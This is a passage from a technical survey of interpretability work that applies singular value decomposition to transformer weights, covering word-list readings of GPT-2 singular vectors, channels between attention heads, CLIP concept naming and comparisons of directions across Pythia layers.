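is a list of about 50,000 scores, each the dot product of u with one token's row. Sorting the scores and reading the top ten or twenty tokens gives the word list for u.

Only singular vectors in the residual stream can be projected to tokens. An MLP maps its input h to W_out f(W_in h), where f is a nonlinear function applied to each hidden neuron. In GPT-2 medium the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the hidden layer has 4,096. The right singular vectors of W_in, its read directions, have 1,024 entries and can be projected, but its left singular vectors have 4,096 entries, one per neuron, and can't. W_out maps the hidden layer back to the residual stream, so its left singular vectors, the write directions, are the ones that can be projected.

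When an attention head copies from a source token, its value matrix W_V shrinks that token's vector from 1,024 numbers to 64, and its output matrix W_O expands the result back to 1,024. No nonlinear function comes between them, so the two act as a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. This output-value (OV) matrix has at most 64 nonzero singular values, and both its read and write directions are in the residual stream. Separate query and key matrices determine how much the head copies from each token.

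If W_OV = U S Vᵀ, component i writes

sᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ

multiplied by the attention paid to the source token. If no later layer interferes, this raises the scores of the tokens at the top of uᵢ's list, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Lists for read directions also make some sense in GPT-2, because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to unembed them. They show which tokens' embeddings the matrix responds to.

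### What the lists contained

Millidge and Black judged about 70 to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks to be interpretable. Many heads had a broad theme, and each vector covered a different part of it. In head 10 of block 22, the theme was reading, writing and media. The second vector had words for writing, the third and fourth had words for recordings, and the seventh had words for social media, especially Twitter. The MLP matrices covered a wider mix of topics, perhaps because each block has 16 heads but only one MLP. Random Gaussian matrices put through the same procedure gave lists with no visible theme.

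The first singular vector was usually an exception and listed the most common tokens. Brown, who had applied SVD to the weights of image networks, reported a similar pattern in them. In a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, the top direction tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many classes. This may happen because training computes weight updates from a layer's inputs, so whatever all the inputs share can come to dominate the weight matrix.

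The singular vectors also became less readable further down the ranking, often starting after about the 30th in OV matrices. In MLP matrices, vectors beyond roughly the hundredth were mostly uninterpretable. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 medium has 1,024 singular vectors, so about a tenth of them are readable. Millidge and Black could not tell whether the other directions carry little meaning or whether projecting them onto tokens fails to reveal it.

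Even a readable list describes its vector incompletely. Millidge and Black also ran the procedure backwards, embedding a set of words and searching the network for matching directions. When they embedded a singular vector's top tokens, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with that vector, so the list accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

Each vector also has two lists, because its sign is arbitrary. The list for −u contains the tokens with the lowest scores on u. Both lists often belong to the same broad topic. In head 3 of block 22, one vector had fire words in one list and ice words in the other. The head pushes towards one list when vᵢ·x is positive and towards the other when vᵢ·x is negative. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks stored features in opposite pairs like this when the two rarely occurred together, and Millidge and Black suggest the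 same reason for fire and ice. If they are right, one singular vector represents two features, and a researcher who reads only the list for u will miss one of them.

### Hand labels and GPT-3 labels

Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 read directions of W_in in each of the 24 blocks by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and they rejected most borderline cases. The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. Within a matrix, the first vector was seldom interpretable, the next ones often were, and those towards the fortieth were less often.

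Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of both MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They used one prompt to get a common theme and another to check whether that theme was right, and counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both. The interpretable share rose from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in later ones, which agrees with the hand labels. But it stayed at about 70–80% from the first singular vector to the thirtieth, whereas the share in the hand labels started low. They call this a major inconsistency.

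The prompt may explain part of the difference between GPT-3's labels and the human labellers' judgements. One of its worked examples is a list of punctuation marks and words such as "the", "and", "a" and "of". The sample answer is that most of them are prepositions, although only five of the 15 items are. The first singular vector's list tends to look like this, so GPT-3 was given an example of accepting the kind of list that the human labellers rejected. Millidge and Black also warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and that the second prompt only partly corrected this.

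A stricter test of the hand labels would mix in lists from random matrices without telling the labeller which were which. Random matrices are also a weak control because they have learned nothing about language. One reader of the post pointed out that SVD of a simple table of word counts per document also gives readable themes, so the lists might reflect which words tend to occur together more than anything specific to the network's computation. A better control would rotate the leading singular vectors among themselves, changing only the axes within the subspace and keeping the unembedding the same. If the rotated vectors gave equally readable lists, the readability would not depend on SVD's choice of directions.

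### Are the singular values too close together?

Another reader objected that some singular values might have been too close together to determine the axes. The post's plot for one OV matrix seemed to show almost every singular value near either 10 or 0, so the vectors with values near 10 would be close to arbitrary mixtures of one another.

The reply was that the plot was misleading because the drop to zero after the 64th value had stretched its logarithmic scale so far that the other values looked equal. When the plot was redrawn without the zeros, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

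If the largest singular value is about 10, each one is on average about 4% smaller than the one before. These gaps are enough to define the vectors, but changing the weights by a few percent could still mix neighbouring ones. The lists are some evidence against heavy mixing, since an even blend of a fire direction and a law direction should list words from both topics. But neighbouring vectors within one head often have related topics, which would make a blend easy to miss. Checking whether the lists stay much the same after a small random change to the weights would settle this.

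Mixing may be a worse problem in the MLP matrices. Millidge and Black report that their singular values follow a power law. If sᵢ is proportional to 1/iᵃ, the relative gap between sᵢ and the next value is about a/i, so it is 20 times smaller at the hundredth vector than at the fifth. Mixing could therefore partly explain why the later vectors are hard to read.

### Readable directions and used directions

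A word list depends only on uᵢ, but what a head writes also depends on the input's score on vᵢ. If real text never has a large score on vᵢ, the list can be readable even though uᵢ makes no difference to the model. The network might also use combinations of several singular vectors, which Millidge and Black say their method can't rule out.

Their deletion experiments partly address this. Subtracting sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from the matrix removes one direction and leaves the others unchanged. They gave GPT-2 medium a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire" and deleted one vector at a time from head 3 of block 22. Deleting the fire vector lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting others did, while deleting an ice vector raised it.

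So the score on the fire vector's read direction was large enough to matter for this prompt. The sign of the effect is less surprising, because block 22 is close to the output and "fire" was near the top of the vector's list. Deleting one vector rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because several blocks do similar work. When a reader asked what would happen if all the uninterpretable directions were deleted at once, Millidge and Black said they hadn't tried it and expected severe damage.

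A model can also use directions that don't translate into meaningful lists of words. Millidge and Black never got meaningful lists from the query-key matrices, which they suspected handle syntax more than meaning. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) examined these matrices in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They studied heads already known to help the model predict which person's name should come next in a sentence. For these heads, one to four pairs of singular vectors were typically enough to account for the extra attention a token received. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values, so it depends on the specific axes that SVD finds.

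The largest contributions often came from vectors with some of the smallest singular values, which are near the end of a list that starts with the largest.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested whether a word list predicts what a direction does. They added a write direction u to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and recorded how every token's score changed. After approximating the final normalisation, they computed the rank correlation between these changes and the scores W_U u.

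| Layers | MLP output directions | Attention output directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For MLPs in the first six layers, the word list reveals almost nothing about the direction's effect, because later layers transform the MLP's output. This fits Millidge and Black's finding that most vectors in GPT-2 medium were unreadable by about block 5. Many of those directions may have a clear function that the unembedding is unsuited to describing.

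The directions in this test came from a modified SVD. Manvi and Tajreen cut each matrix into blocks, usually of 512 columns, and took the top two singular vectors of each block. They argue that this finds more useful directions than SVD of the whole matrix. They score a direction by the share of the squared length of a layer's output that lies along it, minus the share along a random direction. For the MLP output at layer 12, whole-matrix vectors averaged 1.5% and block vectors 12.2%.

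The gap is probably much less impressive than it looks. The default settings give 36 directions per MLP output matrix. If the comparison used all 36, the whole-matrix vectors, which are perpendicular, together account for about 54% of the output. The block vectors' shares would add up to about 440%, which is possible only if many of them point in nearly the same direction. A method can raise its average share by finding one strong direction repeatedly. The average also includes anything the layer adds equally to every token, because the outputs aren't centred.

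### Detectors and effectors in GPT-2's MLPs

Xue and Andrzejak built a fuller method on the same decomposition in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026). ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected it as a spotlight paper. Spotlight papers were in the top 2.2% of 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026).

They treat each component sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ of an MLP weight matrix as a unit, and call its read direction vᵢ the detector and its write direction uᵢ the effector. Their Subspace Contribution Analysis then estimates each unit's direct causal contribution to a given prediction. A word list can't show this, because a unit with a readable effector contributes nothing to a prediction if its detector doesn't respond.

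Xue and Andrzejak compare their method with trained substitutes for parts of the network, such as sparse autoencoders. Across the GPT-2 family, their method identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster. It is also faithful to the weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations it was trained on.

Both advantages come largely from using SVD, which needs no training and whose components always add up to exactly the original matrix. They would do so even if none of them corresponded to a feature. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, SVD is also limited to 1,024 perpendicular directions per matrix in GPT-2 medium. When readers pointed out this limit, Millidge and Black agreed and said they were working on sparse coding in parallel. They hoped that if a network packs related features close together, a singular vector would at least capture something like the average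 of those features.

Features are also harder to follow through an MLP than through an OV matrix. A unit of W_in reads from the residual stream and outputs a pattern over the hidden neurons, but the nonlinear function then mixes the units together before W_out reads the result. A detector in W_in therefore has no single matching effector in W_out, and following a feature through the MLP requires running the model on real inputs.

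### Naming directions in CLIP's attention heads

The image model CLIP maps images and captions into one shared space, so phrases, not just single tokens, can describe directions inside its image network. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues study the last four of 24 layers in an open version of CLIP. Each layer has 16 heads, and each head's OV matrix has 64 singular vectors, for a total of 4,096 across the four layers. The researchers use the model's final projection to map each write direction into the shared space, then compare it with the phrases in ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million concepts.

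Simply taking the nearest phrases, as Millidge and Black did with tokens, can miss part of the meaning. A direction for a red apple might match only "red" or only "apple". Gentile and colleagues instead approximate the direction as a sum of a few phrases with non-negative weights. They start with the closest phrase, fit its weight and compute the remainder r, the part of the direction still unexplained. The next phrase γ is the one with the highest value of

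r·γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the phrases already chosen)

They then refit all the weights and repeat, usually until they have five phrases. With λ = 0, the method optimizes only for reconstruction and tends to pick unrelated phrases. A larger λ keeps the phrases on one topic.

One head's first vector was approximated by phrases about red, such as "pink red" and "red telephone", and another's by phrases about winter scenes. A third combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to represent pairs of things. Replacing all the write directions of the last layer with their phrase approximations barely changed CLIP's accuracy on several classification tasks. The phrases therefore capture most of what the layer's heads contribute to those tasks, even though the reconstructions are imperfect.

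The method that Gentile and colleagues call data-free does use some data. Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, so the method corrects for this by subtracting the average embedding of CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned images.

The editing experiments by Gentile and colleagues are much stronger evidence that a model uses these directions than the deletions in GPT-2, because they include a random control. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats and so misleads a classifier that relies on the background. A language model read the phrases for all 4,096 directions and picked out the directions related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular values of those directions to zero. For comparison, they removed the heads that TextSpan linked to backgrounds. TextSpan is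 an earlier method that describes whole heads from their activations on a large set of images.

| Edit | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, using TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the phrases identify directions with a particular effect. Removing single directions worked only slightly better than removing whole heads, so most of the gain doesn't depend on splitting heads into singular vectors.

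Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening directions related to a task and weakening the rest raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures, while random scaling lowered it slightly. Gentile and colleagues also tried to stop CLIP from retrieving violent or sexual material. Given an unsafe caption, the edited model found the matching safe image among its top ten results 29.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% before. Safe-CLIP, a version trained for this purpose, reached 46.3%. Much of the unsafe content may pass through the MLPs or earlier layers, which the edit did not change.

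Gentile and colleagues did not run a sparse autoencoder on these tasks, so it is unknown whether a trained dictionary would have found better background directions. They compare the two approaches only by what each requires and explains, noting that autoencoders need training and images and describe one image at a time.

They also used SVD to see what fine-tuning changes. Further training on flowers, pets or birds barely changed each head's write directions. The singular vectors of the difference between the new and old weights mostly matched phrases from the new subject, such as dog breeds for the pet dataset.

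Among the four layers tested, earlier ones gave less coherent and less accurate phrases. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers represent simpler visual properties that ConceptNet describes poorly, and that the final projection suits only the final layer's residual stream. The second explanation would also apply to GPT-2 and Gemma, where the unembedding worked best near the output.

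## Singular directions as channels between attention heads

Another way to interpret what an early attention head writes is to find the later heads that read it, since a direction without a readable word list may still matter to a later layer. All heads share the residual stream, so comparing their weights shows how closely one head's write directions line up with another's read directions.

### The read-write expansion

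Let W be the early head's OV matrix and R a matrix through which a later head reads the residual stream. Their SVDs are

W = Σⱼ sⱼ uⱼ vⱼᵀ

R = Σᵢ tᵢ pᵢ rᵢᵀ

The early head writes along the directions uⱼ with strengths sⱼ, and the later head reads along the directions rᵢ with gains tᵢ. An input x to the early head reaches the later one as RWx, where

RW = Σᵢⱼ tᵢ sⱼ (rᵢ·uⱼ) pᵢ vⱼᵀ

Each term is a possible channel. It is strong if the early head writes strongly along uⱼ, the later head reads strongly along rᵢ, and the two directions are nearly parallel.

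A later head can use what it reads in three ways. The signal can affect what the head copies by passing through that head's OV matrix. It can also affect where the head attends by entering the attention score aᵀW_QK b on either the query side or the key side. Here W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, a is the vector of the token receiving information, and b is the vector of a possible source. R is W_QKᵀ if the early head wrote to a (the query side) and W_QK if it wrote to b (the key side).

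Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework measures the total connection with a composition score, C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖). Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the expansion to show that

C² = Σᵢⱼ tᵢ² sⱼ² (rᵢ·uⱼ)² / (Σᵢ tᵢ² × Σⱼ sⱼ²)

This is a weighted average of squared cosines, so it lies between 0 and 1. If one head's directions are rotated at random, the expected value of this average is 1/d, regardless of the singular values.

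Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. The early head writes along (1, 0) with strength 3 and along (0, 1) with strength 2. The later head reads along (0.1, 0.995) with gain 4 and along (0.995, −0.1) with gain 0.2.

| Write direction | Read direction | Strength × gain | Dot product | Weight in RW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.995) | 12 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| (1, 0) | (0.995, −0.1) | 0.6 | 0.995 | 0.60 |
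| (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.995) | 8 | 0.995 | 7.96 |
| (0, 1) | (0.995, −0.1) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.04 |

The third pair accounts for 97% of the sum of squared weights, even though it uses the early head's weaker write direction. Yet the composition score C for the whole matrices is 0.56, below the 0.71 expected by chance in two dimensions. Scored separately, the stronger write component gets 0.11 and the weaker one gets 0.99. The whole-matrix score averages the two, so it can be low even when one component forms a nearly perfect channel.

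### From inhibition heads to a mover head

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) were the first to use SVD to isolate such channels in a language model. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Their main task was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete a sentence like "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna".

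Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already identified the heads that do this. A duplicate-token head detects that "Tom" appears twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to make a mover head attend less to "Tom", so the mover head copies "Anna" instead. Merullo and colleagues studied duplicate-token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0), inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, and mover head 9.9.

Whole-matrix composition scores were often no higher for heads known to interact than for random heads. Splitting the writing head into singular components made these connections much clearer. Among the components of head 8.6, one had a composition score with the mover head five standard deviations above the average. Each inhibition head had a single dominant component, so its channel was one-dimensional, while the duplicate-token head used two components.

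The method did not find every kind of channel. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token and helps induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. This connection runs through the key side, but none of the components Merullo and colleagues examined stood out. Yet in Wang's map, which uses whole-matrix scores, head 4.11 is the strongest key-side writer into every induction head. The signal may be spread over many directions, in which case a search for one dominant component would miss it.

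To test the inhibition channels, Merullo and colleagues measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the best-aligned component from one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. When they instead kept only the best-aligned component in each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. Alignment with the later head was therefore a much better guide to which components mattered than singular value was, but more than half of the difference still depended on the other components.

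They next replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its channel's write direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the head suppressed the name in the first position or the second. The signal therefore encodes a position in the sentence, regardless of which name is there.

Interventions on a subspace can mislead, because an artificial change may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore swapped the channels' contents between nearly identical prompts. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5%, so the channels carry much of the signal, but it changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases. On these measures, a baseline reported by Makelov and colleagues had scored −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised for this task had scored 111.5% and 45.1%.

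The same channels limit how well GPT-2 handles longer lists. In a second task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model must name the missing one. Moving along a single channel could direct the mover head only to the first or last object. When three channels were combined, different regions of the resulting three-dimensional space selected different objects, but the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects.

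Setting the channels to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The intervention uses the answer's position, so it shows that the mover head can use a better signal but not how the model could produce one.

Merullo and colleagues also found a one-dimensional inhibition channel in Pythia-160m. But they warn that rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position, prevent a clean calculation of query and key composition.

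*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) extends the approach to the signals between GPT-2's attention heads on actual prompts. It measures how much earlier heads contribute to a mover head's input. When the measurement included all the singular components, many heads scored highly and the known connections did not stand out. Using only a small set of components recovered those connections.

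### Several functions within one head

Merullo and colleagues looked for signals passing between heads. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) instead asked whether one head performs several functions along different singular directions. They also applied SVD to the MLPs of GPT-2 small.

They first folded each bias into its weight matrix by adding a constant 1 to the input:

Wx + b = [b  W] [1; x]

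SVD of [b W] then covers the whole linear step. However, the read directions become harder to interpret, because they are perpendicular in a space with one extra coordinate and need not be perpendicular in the residual stream. The decomposition also depends on the choice of 1 as the constant. Using 10 instead and dividing b by 10 would give the same outputs but generally different singular vectors.

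Ahmad and colleagues then gave each singular direction a mask mᵢ between 0 and 1 and trained the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions p_M are from the original predictions p, and the second encourages small masks. The model's weights stayed fixed. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she", and completing a range of years with a later year.

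| Task | Directions pruned | Accuracy before and after | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 79%, 70% | 77% |
| Later year | 95.2% | Not reported | 33% |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 77%, 75% | 86% |

The gender result is the most convincing. When the model predicts years, many answers can be correct, so a prediction that differs from the original isn't necessarily wrong, but an exact match rate of 33% still reproduces the model's behaviour poorly. The learned selection of directions matched the original predictions better than the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection did.

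Pruning also removes less than the percentages suggest. In the OV and MLP matrices, Ahmad and colleagues replaced a pruned direction's score with its score on an altered prompt x′ that has a different answer. The matrix therefore outputs

Σᵢ sᵢ (mᵢ vᵢ·x + (1 − mᵢ) vᵢ·x′) uᵢ

A zero mask removes a direction entirely in the QK matrices, but in the other matrices the direction still contributes whatever the two prompts have in common.

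Head 11.7's strongest write direction has a singular value of 22.07 and a word list full of "her" and "herself", but its mask is almost zero. The average score on its read direction is 0.755 for "he" prompts and 0.774 for "she" prompts, so the head pushes towards feminine words by about the same amount in both. The mask correctly shows that the direction doesn't distinguish the two cases, but not that the model would work normally without the push.

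Ahmad and colleagues examined the QK matrix of head 9.6, another mover head, for evidence that one head can have several functions. The first singular direction gives a high attention score to the first token of the prompt. The seventh separates names from actions, with average scores of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for actions. The 28th gives higher scores to names, especially when they first appear. The masks for these directions are 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97 respectively, so training preserved the 28th most fully of the three.

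These descriptions fit the examples, but perpendicular directions can evidently share a function. The seventh and 28th directions both favour names. In head 9.9, the first and seventh directions both detect the start of the prompt, as do the first and fifth in head 10.0.

The pronoun experiments test causation more directly. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the scores on the gender-related directions with their averages for the opposite gender. At normal strength, this flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the singular values raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five flipped every prediction. The directions clearly influence the choice, but the model must also use something else to favour "she", since replacing the scores at normal strength rarely changes that answer.

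### Reader-writer PCA

A channel between two heads may be part of a larger group of directions that many heads use. Wang looked for these shared directions by combining the weights of all the heads in a model. The method, reader-writer PCA, computes the share of each matrix's squared weights that lies along a unit vector v, which is ‖Wv‖²/‖W‖² for a matrix that reads from the residual stream and ‖Wᵀv‖²/‖W‖² for one that writes to it.

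Adding up the shares gives vᵀGv, where

G = Σ_readers WᵀW/‖W‖² + Σ_writers WWᵀ/‖W‖²

The sum includes the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, along with the token embedding, the unembedding and the position embedding if the model has one. It excludes the MLPs. Dividing by ‖W‖² gives each matrix equal weight. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular, and the leading ones are the directions the heads use most overall.

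Induction depends on position, so to find the directions that matter for it, Wang selected the two of the ten leading eigenvectors with the highest ratio of position coupling to token coupling. Coupling is the same share, calculated for the position or token embedding matrix. Pythia has no position embedding matrix, so Wang estimated one by averaging middle-layer activations at each position over sequences of random tokens. The selection for Pythia therefore uses activations, although G comes from the weights.

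To test the two directions, Wang removed them from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding, then ran the model on a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Normally, the loss is much lower on the copy because the model can repeat the first block. The table shows how much of this advantage disappeared and, after the slash, how many nats the loss on ordinary text rose. For comparison, Wang also removed either the first two principal directions of middle-layer activations or the two outlier dimensions, the coordinates with the largest activations.

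| Model | Outlier dimensions | Activation PCA | Reader-writer PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 57.5% / 4.2 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 92.3% / 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.2% / 5.1 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 82.5% / 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | −19.0% / 1.8 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 81.8% / 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 35.4% / 2.4 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 95.8% / 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 83.5% / 6.9 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 85.9% / 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 36.5% / 8.4 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 89.5% / 8.6 |

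Removing two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the advantage in any of these models.

In GPT-2, the reader-writer directions are fairly specific to induction. Removing them from GPT-2 small raised the loss on the first random block only slightly, from 12.56 to 12.84, while removing the activation-PCA directions raised it to 18.40. Part of activation PCA's large effect was therefore general damage to the model.

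The Pythia results are much weaker evidence for an induction-specific subspace. A rise of 8 nats means the geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct next token is roughly 3,000 times lower. A model damaged that badly could lose its ability to copy along with most of its other abilities.

The comparison is also biased toward reader-writer PCA, because only its directions were selected for their connection to position. When Wang removed the top two eigenvectors of G in Pythia-160m without selecting for position, the advantage fell by 46%, close to the 42% for activation PCA. A fairer test would use the same position ratio to choose from the ten leading activation-PCA directions.

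Position alone doesn't explain the results either. Removing the two main directions of the position matrix destroyed only 2–32% of the advantage in four of the six models. In Pythia-2.8B, however, it destroyed 87.9% and harmed performance on ordinary text less than removing the reader-writer directions did.

### Do perpendicular directions have independent functions?

Ahmad and colleagues describe singular directions as independent computations, but they acknowledge that the link between singular directions and functions "lacks formal justification". SVD guarantees only that the directions are orthogonal. Scores along them can still be correlated, and the model combines the directions' contributions in nonlinear steps.

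The softmax is one such step. Suppose a head chooses between two names and each of two singular components adds 2 to the correct name's attention score. With both components, the correct name gets 98% of the attention. Removing either one lowers this by 10 percentage points to 88%, and removing the other as well lowers it by another 38 points to 50%. Each component's measured importance therefore depends on whether the other is present, and a mask trained to be sparse may drop one because the other is still there.

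Something like this seems to happen in the year task. One direction in head 9.1 gives its highest attention score to the relevant year in 90.9% of prompts, but its mask is nearly zero. Several other directions in the same head have the same function, and their masks are 1.

Normalisation also links perpendicular directions. Wang folds LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights but still has to divide by the standard deviation of the whole vector. If a centred vector has two perpendicular parts of lengths 3 and 4, its total length is 5. Removing the longer part reduces the total length to 3, so the other part, once normalised, is 5/3 times as large as it was before the removal.

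A successful mask also shows only that the directions it keeps are sufficient under the test's conditions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using masks over the connections between components rather than over singular directions. After finding one set of connections in GPT-2 for identifying indirect objects, they searched for another while penalising overlap with the first. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but the model chose the correct name every time with either set kept and all other connections set to zero. They also found a set of just three connections that worked, and after removing any one of the three, they could still find another working set.

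Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally contains many mechanisms for the same task, but the search itself may have created some of them. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. The second set therefore works in isolation but not alongside the rest of the network, so its success in isolation is weak evidence that the intact model uses it in the same way.

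Other evidence suggests that real redundancy is also common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2-7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes how Méloux and colleagues enumerated every candidate explanation in small networks and found that several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour.

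Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their masks, which can only keep or suppress the singular directions SVD provides. If a function lies along a mixture of two singular vectors, the mask may have to keep both, making one function look like two. Retraining the masks on randomly rotated directions would test this. In Franco and colleagues' rotation test, the choice of axes mattered for some QK matrices, which is evidence that those axes are useful but doesn't show that they correspond to independent functions.

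One could test directly whether directions act independently by removing them separately and then together. Independent effects on the output would add up. Wang ran this kind of test on whole heads in GPT-2 small. Removing head 4.11 destroyed 1.9% of the copying advantage, removing 24 other heads from the same group destroyed 13.5%, and removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%.

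## Following directions through the layers of Pythia

A channel between two of GPT-2's heads works only if the later head reads the direction that the earlier one wrote to. Every layer in between also adds to the residual stream, so a direction that represents one thing at layer 5 may represent another at layer 20. Much of the research on how directions change across layers uses Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI, the research group that trained them, released checkpoints from throughout training.

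### Angle, scores and effect

Directions in two layers can match in three ways. They can point the same way in the residual stream, which their dot product measures. They can have the same scores, so that tokens with high scores on one at layer 5 also have high scores on the other at layer 20. Or they can have the same effect, so that pushing the activations along either one changes the model's output in the same way. Computing the dot product requires no data, comparing scores requires activations from both layers, and comparing effects requires running the rest of the model.

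These tests can give conflicting results. For example, if the layer after the two-neuron layer from the first section adds F(h) = (−h₁ − h₂, h₁ − h₂) to h, the result is h′ = (−h₂, h₁), which is h rotated by 90 degrees.

| Example | h | h′ | Score of h on (1, 0) | Score of h′ on (0, 1) | Score of h′ on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) | 1 | 1 | −3 |
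| 3 | (−3, −1) | (1, −3) | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, −3) | (3, −1) | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores on (1, 0) before the layer are identical to the scores on (0, 1) after it, although the two directions are at right angles. The effects match too, because pushing h one unit along (1, 0) moves h′ one unit along (0, 1). A researcher who kept using (1, 0) after the layer would get scores that have a correlation of −0.6 with the original scores.

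Two directions can have the same scores but affect the output differently. Suppose a layer copies neuron 1's value into an unused third dimension, and later layers use only the copy. The original direction and the copy's direction then have the same scores, but only shifting the activations along the copy's direction changes the output.

Even when a layer is a simple linear map, h′ = Ah, scores and effects can lead to different directions. A push along v arrives as a push along Av. The direction w that gives the old scores has to satisfy w·Ah = v·h for every h, so w = (A⁻¹)ᵀv. Take

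```
A = | 1  1 |
    | 0  1 |
```

which turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, h₂). A push along (1, 0) is still along (1, 0) afterwards, but recovering the old score h₁ now takes the dot product with (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away. The two answers agree for every v only if A is a rotation or reflection, because then (A⁻¹)ᵀ = A. This is a good reason to ask how close the map between two layers is to a rotation.

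### Principal angles and the best rotation

Comparing directions one pair at a time can miss a match between groups. Let the columns of V₁ be k perpendicular unit vectors from one layer and the columns of V₂ be k from another. Any unit vector in the span of V₁ is V₁a for some unit vector a, and any in the span of V₂ is V₂b for some unit vector b, so their dot product is aᵀ(V₁ᵀV₂)b. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of V₁ᵀV₂. The singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, and the singular vectors give the directions that form each angle.

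For example, let V₁ contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let V₂ contain (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). Then

```
V₁ᵀV₂ = | 0  0.6 |
        | 1  0   |
```

The diagonal is zero, so the two first directions are orthogonal to each other, and so are the two second directions. But the singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the subspaces share a line and their other principal angle is 53 degrees. Swaps like this are common in PCA when two variances are close.

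The principal angles here are between subspaces of the residual stream, so they measure whether directions point the same way, not whether their scores agree. Canonical correlations, which compare scores, are also cosines of principal angles, but between subspaces with one coordinate per example. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional stream overlap slightly by chance, with a mean squared cosine of 10/768, or 0.013, and a largest cosine of about 0.2.

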